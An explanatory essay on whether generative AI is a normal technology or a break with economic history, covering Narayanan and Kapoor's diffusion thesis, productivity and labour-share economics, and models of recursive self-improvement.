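# Is Generative AI an Ordinary Technology or a Break with Economic History?

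## What the two sides disagree about

Generative AI systems, chiefly large language models and the agents built on them, produce text, code, images or actions on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists, technologists and investors have disagreed about what kind of technology generative AI is in economic terms. One side sees a powerful but familiar kind of technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. The other side expects a lasting break in the long-run growth rate or in the economic role of human labour.

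Events in 2026 have sharpened the disagreement without settling it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. Independent mathematicians then verified it with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Claude also writes more than 80% of the new production code that Anthropic merges, according to Ghosh (2026), *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. Google's chief executive put AI's share of new code there at 75% in April, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. The American economy as a whole has changed much less. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019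 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947, and nearly half of the period had passed before ChatGPT appeared.

### Two views of the same technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University named the first view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because somebody has to turn a capable model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each step takes time, and a better model does little to speed up most of them. Firms meet the same obstacles with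 AI as with any business technology. The technology publisher O'Reilly lists, among others, regulation, security worries, resistance inside organisations and integration costs, meaning what a firm spends beyond the price of the tool. In O'Reilly's scenario, the returns are real but come in small steps, and expectations crash before realistic adoption begins.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean small. In their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology, they place their own expectations about labour towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. They forecast that AI's effects will be slow even if the models improve fast, so their view does not depend on progress stalling. When the launch of GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in the essay surged, they told these new sympathisers that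 they had probably misunderstood it. By their own logic, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough such as the Riemann proof would settle on its own whether they are right.

The opposing view starts from what AI may become able to do. Earlier machines took over only some tasks, so people always had scarce labour to sell. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what happens if AI can do every cognitive task a person can, and AI with advanced robots can do every physical one. When machines can also do all these tasks more cheaply than people, the economy has reached full automation. Many holders of the view add a second mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects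 AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. On this account the comparison with electricity is misleading, because electricity could not do the research that improved it. In O'Reilly's version of this future, the economic consequences arrive within the decade, with capital's share of output rising steeply and labour's share falling.

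### Four questions inside one

Each view is a bundle, and a person who accepts or rejects the whole bundle answers several questions at once. Four of them concern the economy:

- How fast do firms and people adopt AI?
- How much does AI raise the level of output?
- Does AI change the growth rate for good?
- Does AI move income from labour to capital?

The adoption question covers both how many firms use AI and how much of their work it does. A company that has bought every employee a chatbot licence and one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI agents have both adopted AI, but the effect is likely to show only in the second company's output.

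The question about the level of output usually concerns labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 100 loaves in ten hours of work has a labour productivity of ten loaves an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does a similar calculation for the country by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked, which includes the hours of employees, proprietors and unpaid family workers.

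Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment or because they use what they have better. Suppose the bakery buys 10% more oven capacity and bakes 4% more bread in the same hours. If capital accounts for about 40% of its costs, the new ovens explain the whole gain, since 40% of 10% is 4%. Suppose instead that the bakers rearrange the kitchen and get the extra 4% out of the old ovens. Labour productivity rises by 4% either way. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises only when the bakers rearrange the kitchen. Economists estimate it as a remainder:

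growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Building data centres for AI adds capital on a very large scale, which can raise output per hour even if nobody has yet found a better way of working.

Whether generative AI is a discontinuity depends mostly on its effect on productivity growth, which is easy to confuse with its effect on the level of productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb to illustrate the difference. As workplaces installed bulbs, people saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour grew faster for a time. Once everybody had bulbs, growth returned to its old rate, but from a permanently higher level.

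A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer than a single invention such as the light bulb. Baily and colleagues define it by three conditions: wide adoption, many knock-on innovations, and continual improvement of the technology itself. Their example is the electric dynamo. Factories had used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Wiring and motors wasted less power, and once the belts were gone, owners found that they could lay out the factory differently. Each such step raises growth for a time, and the gains overlap. Inventions that make research itself more efficient, such as the compound microscope, can also raise growth for a sustained period. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both kinds of technology, but they expect its integration into the economy to take a long time.

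Even so, a longer lift in growth need not be permanent. Average US income per person has stayed close to a trend of 2% growth a year since 1870, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out in a discussion of Jones's work. The obvious exceptions are the Great Depression and the rebound during the Second World War. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years and grows about twentyfold in 150. Baily and colleagues list sixteen examples of general-purpose technologies, starting with the domestication of plants. Six of them belong to the twentieth century, including electricity, the motor vehicle, the computer and the internet, yet the 2% trend did not lastingly change. Such inventions may have kept growth from falling below 2%. If so, AI could be among the greatest inventions ever made and still only keep US growth at its usual rate for another generation or so.

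Data from the first years could not show whether AI had brought a one-off gain or a lasting rise in growth. If an economy grows 2% a year and AI adds a single gain of 10% spread over ten years, growth runs at about 3% for the decade and then returns to 2%. If AI instead lifts growth to 3% permanently, the economy is also about 10% richer after ten years than it would have been without AI. After fifty years, it is still 10% richer with the one-off gain, but 63% richer with the permanent rise in growth.

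The question about income concerns the labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay. The rest, roughly, is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and firms. If the bakery adds $1,000 of value a week and pays $600 in wages, its labour share is 60%. If it then installs a machine, and its added value rises to $1,500 and its wage bill to $660, the workers earn 10% more but their share falls to 44%. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls, and when people argue about whether AI will "hurt workers", often some mean wages and others mean the labour share.

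Whether labor's share rises or falls as machines get cheaper depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity between hammers and carpenters is near zero. A workshop with ten carpenters needs ten hammers, and if the price of hammers halves, it still buys ten, so it spends less on hammers and a larger share of its costs goes to the carpenters. A robot that drives nails unaided can replace a carpenter, so once it costs less than one, the workshop buys robots and lets carpenters go.

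Cheaper machines raise labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below 1, and lower it if the elasticity is above 1. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 5% more machinery per worker, which is too little to make up for the lower price, so the labour share rises. If the elasticity is 2, they use about 20% more and the capital share rises. AI might start out as a tool for office workers and become more like a replacement for them as it takes on more of each job, so past estimates of the elasticity are only a rough guide to its future value.

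### How the answers come apart

A country could adopt AI far faster than it adopted electricity and still get only a one-time gain in output, as with the light bulb. Suppose every office takes up an AI assistant within three years, and the assistant raises output per hour by 5% in total by shortening drafting and searching. Growth would rise from 2% to about 3.7% for those three years. It would then return to 2% if later versions offered offices little that they needed and nobody built new products around the assistant. The labour share would stay the same if people still had to judge, sell, check and sign, because firms would want the assistant and the worker together.

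Suppose AI spreads slowly in another country. Regulators are cautious, firms take forty years to reorganise, and for nearly all that time each trade keeps a few tasks that only people can do. Those tasks hold back the rest, so growth stays near 2% and the labour share barely moves. An economist in the thirty-ninth year would have good grounds for calling AI a normal technology. Then machines become able to do the remaining tasks more cheaply than people, including designing and building more machines, and the number of workers no longer limits output. If the machines produce goods each year worth 30% of their own value, the owners invest half of this in new machines, and 5% of the stock wears out, then the stock and output both grow by 10% a year. That is five times the old growth rate, and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

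Professional AI forecasters hold mixed positions of this kind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so the two disagree much more about how fast the change will happen than about where it ends. Jones also combines views from both camps. He thinks it is distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects "weak links" to delay most of the benefit. These are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit the gain from improving the others.

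Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of such mixtures. They contrast their position with *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and others' scenario of superintelligence arriving soon, and argue that the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, so combining them may lead to contradictions. The warning is fair when applied to causes, because a person who thinks outside constraints will hold AI back in hospitals and banks should have some reason for thinking they won't do so elsewhere. It applies less to the four questions, which are about outcomes, and Erdil's answers to them are consistent with one another. The sharpest disagreement about causes concerns self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would carry AI past limits outside the AI systems, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

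Part of the disagreement is only about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), separates what AI can do, where people deploy it, and how far it transforms society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement to forecasters predicting different things on this list. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116. These dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because both questions asked when such machines would be feasible, not when firms would adopt them. The main difference was that one question was about tasks and the other about occupations.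 Better definitions would not settle the whole dispute, because Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

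## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change is mostly about people and organisations. Set out in numbered steps, the argument of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay runs as follows:

1. Invention, innovation and diffusion are separate stages, and each has its own pace.
2. AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
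3. The limits on deployment lie largely outside the AI system, in habits, organisations, laws and the need to test things in the real world.
4. Better models therefore do not remove those limits.

They offer their forecast of decades as the median outcome and attach no probability to it.

The four steps imply that economic effects lag behind inventions, but the lag could be three years or thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. Their argument therefore also depends on the assumption that people and organisations will adapt to AI about as slowly as they adapted to those technologies, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

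### From a model to an economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" to mean the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Diffusion is the social process by which use spreads, and it can require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, one company trains a new language model (invention), another builds a legal research tool on it (innovation), and law firms then adopt the tool in large numbers (diffusion).

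Progress at one stage is a poor guide to progress at the next. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall of the subject and mostly leaves out skills that are hard to test on a computer. Evaluators can easily check whether a model has sorted clients' requests into the right area of law. Court filings are much harder to judge because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating such work would change the profession most.

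In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gives each stage its own yardstick and its own causes of delay:

| Stage | Narayanan's example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | The last stretch of product work, and the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
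| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of chatbot users overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. They think instant availability has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. It has made adoption feel much faster, because people must decide whether to adopt each new use as soon as they hear of it. By contrast, people who waited years for home computers to become cheaper had time to get used to the idea.

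Their best example of a limit outside the technology is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though everyone can see the harm in delaying upgrades. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while other parts still hold the job up. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads. An AI system may have to learn it on the spot, separately in each firm, and privacy rules can stop firms from pooling what their systems learn.

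The claim that AI's effects depend on deployment is weaker for harms than for benefits. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A hospital may need years to use AI well, but a criminal trying to break into its network does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about misuse therefore depends on a different argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and how well society prepares. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but rejected their view of the risks, which is consistent with their reasoning because they regard the two arguments as separable.

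### Why they expect decades in high-risk uses

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence that AI is adopted slowly comes from decisions that can seriously hurt people. They and their colleagues had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, usually a regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

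Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the lag in AI adoption to safety. For example, Epic, a maker of medical-records software, sold a system that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In old records, the system was therefore partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made, and that clue was missing for new patients. After such failures, regulators want proof before they allow a system into use, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's AI Act to keep adoption slow for such uses.

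The second source of delay is learning by doing. AlphaZero, a program by Google's DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the software. This loop took more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round much larger than the one before. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss how such testing slows a product down, both because the developer has to wait for failures to happen and because people may refuse to be test subjects while the developer fixes the bugs.

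This evidence supports the claim that caution causes delay, but it does not show that all the delay comes from outside the AI system. Epic's tool failed because of a flaw in the tool, and a better-built one would not have used antibiotics as a predictor. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect methods for catching such errors to improve a great deal. Even a flawless system would need time to convince doctors and regulators. Progress in AI can therefore remove some of the delay in high-risk uses, but it is unclear how much.

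### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, now gives more than half a million rides a week. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*

On 11 November, California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. Carscoops (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that by the end of the month the company had also issued two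 safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

Much of this fits the normal-technology view. More than twenty years into the development of self-driving cars, a regulator can still withdraw access to a whole class of road, and the cars' excellent average performance did not prevent this. Odd failures also tend to appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes how Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly, which hardly any engineer would have thought to test for.

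Proving that self-driving cars are safe also takes a great deal of driving, because fatal crashes are rare. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, the chance of driving 300 million miles without one is about 5%. A company would therefore have to drive roughly 300 million miles with no fatal crash before it could be 95% confident that its cars were safer in this respect. Smarter software does not shorten the distance, and a major update arguably means starting again from zero. A larger fleet or a simulator that regulators trusted would cover the distance sooner.

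But California acted because the cars had driven badly. If they had recognised a closed road and understood what a line of patrol cars meant, the state would have had no reason to step in. On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people outside the laboratory decide how fast the cars spread, but less clearly right that better models leave this external limit unchanged.

They do not defend every such limit either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of preserving the status quo for its own sake. They published this on 10 November, the day before the California ban.

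### Drug discovery or clinical trials

Some people who expect superintelligence also expect it to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues also think clinical trials are the bottleneck.

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cut discovery to a few days, the drug would arrive after about eight years instead of twelve. Even a nearly unlimited improvement in one stage would make the whole process only about one and a half times as fast.

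AI could increase the number of new drugs without making trials any shorter. If one in ten drugs entering trials works, and AI chooses candidates well enough to raise this to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many useful drugs. Better discovery would ease the bottleneck because fewer trials would go to drugs that fail. Whether AI can choose candidates this well depends on biology, not on how important trials are.

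In a 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that whether AI could outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They think it should not and will not, so AI could not do the researcher's whole job, however capable it became. They extend the point to social knowledge, such as the effects of an economic policy, because gaining it can require experiments on people and organisations.

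The argument shows that AI will not replace the whole job, but medical progress could still speed up, since people could go on authorising and supervising trials while AI designed them, recruited participants and analysed the results. Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar lesson, asking what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation and how regulatory institutions might change. Drug testing would become much faster only if AI produced accurate simulations and regulators accepted them as evidence.

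### Whether history binds a technology that can help install itself

One weakness in the analogy with earlier technologies is that AI can help with its own installation. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, convert the old data, draft training material and answer staff questions. If AI does some of this work, it may spread faster than earlier technologies did.

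*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects more broadly that electricity is the wrong comparison, because earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their minds, while AI imitates the mind itself. It also argues that one of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting claims is out of date. They had written that general AI methods had never come close to removing the manual work of building products. Their example was social media, where companies still needed something like a million lines of ordinary code around the model that recommends posts. The paper responds that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. The share of new code that AI writes at Anthropic and Google also supports this response. In software at least, better models have taken over much of the work of turning a model into a product.

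Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles are human and legal rather than technical. People still need time to learn, managers have to agree on who does what, and somebody has to accept legal responsibility. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce an AI system for insurance claims: twelve for software and data, six for training, and six for contracts and approvals. If AI agents cut the software work to two months and the training to three, the project takes 11 months. That is less than half the original time, but better agents could save at most another five months, because contracts and approvals would still take six.

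If whole economies behaved like this hospital, a diffusion that once took forty years would take a little under twenty. Narayanan and Kapoor could still describe that as decades, but only barely. New firms could shorten it further, because a company that starts out with AI has no old procedures to replace. The objection therefore weakens the case for a long delay more than the case for any delay.

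The critic does not expect rapid upheaval at work, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The critic's objection is that slow adoption reveals something about institutions but little about the technology, and that a change can take fifty years and still be unlike any earlier one.

The two positions conflict less about the distant future than the papers' titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict it. They describe a world with AI much more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. A person could accept everything they say about the next few decades and still expect a discontinuity later.

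Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human labour would not be superfluous even if machines one day did everything that people do now. When a machine takes over a task, they say, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, including work that does not exist today. The critic asks what work would be left once AI can think, energy is cheap and humanoid robots can do the lifting. Some buyers may go on paying for things because a person made them, but the critic doubts that this would employ enough people, especially in poor countries. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works only if people keep an advantage in some of the new tasks. People kept one when machines could do some things and not others, but that history is weak evidence about machines that could learn each new task as soon as it appeared.

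### How the thesis has moved

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that the core of the thesis is a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society, with many points at which people can intervene. On their account, anyone who accepts this causal picture holds the thesis, whatever effects they expect AI to have. They happily accepted many readers' description of the thesis as "almost tautological". They consider it a very weak claim and think that people who look for something more exotic in it have misunderstood it.

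That answer makes the thesis easier to defend but weakens it. Almost nobody denies that a model has to reach users before it affects the economy. If that is the whole claim, it would hold even if AI transformed every industry in a country within five years. The forecast that AI's effects will take decades is a strong claim that could turn out wrong, but it does not follow from the causal chain. The restatement also says that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external to it, but reasons why societies should keep a limit are not evidence that they will.

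Some predictions in the 2025 essay could fail sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models beat the median public forecaster and whose trend line implies they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor have replied that forecasting is unlike chess, because a well-trained team with simple tools can already get nearly all the accuracy that the data allow. If they are right, AI should match such teams but not do much better.

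The evidence on persuasion is less direct. The critic cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, argued more persuasively than people in most one-to-one debates. Winning a debate is much easier than talking people into harming themselves. The critic also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but they do not show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person. Both predictions are about the limits of AI's abilities, so if they failed, it would weaken the wider worldview more than the argument about slow diffusion.

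By July 2026, Narayanan had attached a condition to the thesis. In his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said in the first sentence of his argument that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some future discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's later effects look very different from its past ones. In April 2025, he and Kapoor had written that their argument held even if AI methods could improve without any speed limit. In September 2025, they said that it held even if AI learned to improve itself, and put their concession on that point in a footnote.

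He kept his other claims. His second point in Seoul was that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work, and his third was that jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt a great deal. He said that someone who expects AI to replace nearly all work within a few years may sensibly try to get rich before then, while someone who expects it to amplify people's abilities should spend those years learning skills that complement it. In his view, a person who wrongly bets on replacement misses perhaps the best time in history to build such skills. He did not dwell on the opposite mistake of building skills that AI then makes worthless.

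In a November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and placed it on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. People at the top left take only the potential seriously. The essay places many chief executives of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to keep people safe. People at the bottom right treat today's professions, procedures and rules as fixed and think technology must fit them. The founders put themselves at the top right, where people take both seriously, and complain that few others have joined them.

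The chart separates how much change a person expects from AI from how quickly they expect it, two judgements that the word "normal" had combined. A person can therefore expect enormous change that arrives slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already admitted in September 2025 that, in an ideal world, "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They have made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement their first line of research, although AI agents have so far failed their tests of open-ended research.

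Their view of bottlenecks has also changed, at least in emphasis. In 2025 they cited slow institutions mainly as a reason to expect gradual effects. Now they also want to reform those institutions so that benefits such as new drugs arrive sooner. If the reforms work, AI will spread faster than the history of electricity suggests, so their forecast that diffusion will take decades now partly assumes that the reforms they support will fail.

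Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects to the word "normal" itself. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a California State University series on AI in education, Watters (2026) argued that calling AI normal places it in a long line of technologies that all move toward "progress", so that accepting it looks like the only option. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose book *Forces of Production* describes how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. On this view, engineers build what the powerful will pay for rather than simply discovering the next machine, so the useful question about AI is who decides what gets built.

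Part of Watters's criticism does not apply to what Narayanan and Kapoor argue. She takes "normal" to mean that AI is one more mundane technology, which they deny, and their essay expressly rejects the idea that technology determines its own future. In one of his World Bank slides, Narayanan tells the audience to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence, a view close to Watters's own.

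The chart gives her objection more force than the original essay did. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing change can gain valuable time, but that preserving the status quo as a goal in itself stands in the way of progress. The chart would put a teachers' union that wants no AI in classrooms, because it thinks children learn better without it, in the same corner as a profession protecting its fees. It has no place for people who take both the technology and its obstacles seriously and still want to refuse it. Their refusal would still affect how fast AI spreads, because people who decline to use it are one of the external limits on which Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends.

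## The argument that AI breaks the pattern

People who expect a discontinuity often treat three separate claims as one. They expect AI to do the whole range of human work, to speed up its own development, and to install itself in firms without the delays that slowed earlier technologies. A person can hold any one of these without the others. An AI company might automate nearly all of its research while no robot can change a hospital bed. An AI bookkeeper that set itself up in an afternoon would spread quickly even if it could do nothing else.

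Only the claim that AI can do all human work leads directly to a discontinuity. If machines can do everything more cheaply than people, labour loses its old economic role, whether that takes ten years or a hundred. The claims that AI will improve and install itself mainly affect when this happens, but an early date such as 2030 is hard to defend without them.

### Covering all human work

A newsletter writer, theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, states this claim as a short proof from three premises:

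1. There is some number of jobs.
2. If AI does a job better than a person, AI will end up doing that job.
3. AI can do everything better than a person.

If the premises hold, AI will do all the existing jobs and any new ones it creates. This reasoning is valid, and it answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people will move on to new tasks.

Premise 2 is too simple. Suppose an hour of computing time can produce legal research worth $200 or bookkeeping worth $30, and AI is better than people at both. While computing time is scarce, its owner will use it for legal research, and a human clerk will keep doing the books for $25 an hour. The clerk loses the job only when computing time is so plentiful that an hour of it costs less than the clerk. Firms must also decide to switch. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines transformative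 AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people and so, "if implemented", fully automates labour. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about diffusion concern that condition.

People usually attack premise 3. theahura has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do a particular thing that people do, and suggests a general method of paying people to be recorded at work and training the next model on the recordings. Physical work is no longer an obvious exception. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes robots that folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate. A failure rate of about one in 110 would be acceptable in a laundry but not for lifting patients out of bed.

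theahura's argument could be right about how far automation will eventually go without showing when it will get there. Even if nobody can name a task that AI could never learn, some tasks may take far longer to learn than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to training in which models make their own attempts and quickly find out whether they succeeded. In biology, the feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Recordings have a similar limit, since a camera can capture a manager's decision years before anyone knows whether it was a good one.

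### When research feeds on itself

The claim that AI will accelerate its own development has four premises:

1. AI can do a large and growing share of the work of AI research.
2. Better software lets the same computer chips do more of that work.
3. The extra work improves the software faster than further improvements get harder to find.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as computing power for experiments, runs short.

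Premise 3 has a precise form. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Let E be all the research effort that people and machines have put in so far. If the software level grows as a power of cumulative effort, then, in suitable units,

A = E^r

and each doubling of effort multiplies A by 2^r. Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to A:

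increase in E per year = c × A = c × E^r

where c is a constant. Dividing by E gives the growth rate of effort, c × E^(r−1). If r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, and progress explodes. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays the same and progress is exponential. If r is below 1, each improvement buys less than the next one costs, and progress slows.

Suppose the first doubling of cumulative effort takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. If r is 1.2, the software is 2.3 times as good after the first doubling, so the second takes about 10 months and the third about 9. If r is 0.8, the software is only 1.7 times as good, and the second and third doublings take about 14 and 16 months. A small difference in r can therefore decide whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r stays at 1.2, the formula gives infinite progress in under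 eight years. Real progress would stop short of that because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gathers earlier estimates and adds a new one:

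| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below 1. Forethought's earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew.

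Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, work out what such values of r would mean once AI does all the research. They start from today's pace, at which better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. If r stayed at the average of three past estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times that pace within about 17 months.

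They also explain why the estimates may be too high. Computing power grew very quickly in the years the data cover, so some gains that look like better software may have depended on more chips. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen with roughly the same number of chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which could make them too low.

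By Tadepalli's own estimate, efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields on tasks AI can already do, rises about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of these growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli's condition also requires AI to take over new kinds of research task, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do will slow the rest. But without gains in efficiency, taking over new tasks only divides the same chips among more work. Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times and found that both requirements were met in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the draws only span the published evidence. The result depended mostly on the rate of efficiency gains. None of the fifth of draws with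 the slowest gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Why scarce computing power may break the loop

Even with r above 1, the loop could stall for lack of chips. Researchers have to test their ideas about training, and tests use computing power. A laboratory with enough chips for ten large experiments could test only ten ideas at once, even if a million AI researchers proposed a million ideas.

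More efficient software may not remove this limit. It reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also lets the laboratory train a more powerful model on the same chips. If an experiment is useful only when it is at least a tenth of the size of the laboratory's best model, experiments must grow along with the model, and the laboratory can again run only ten.

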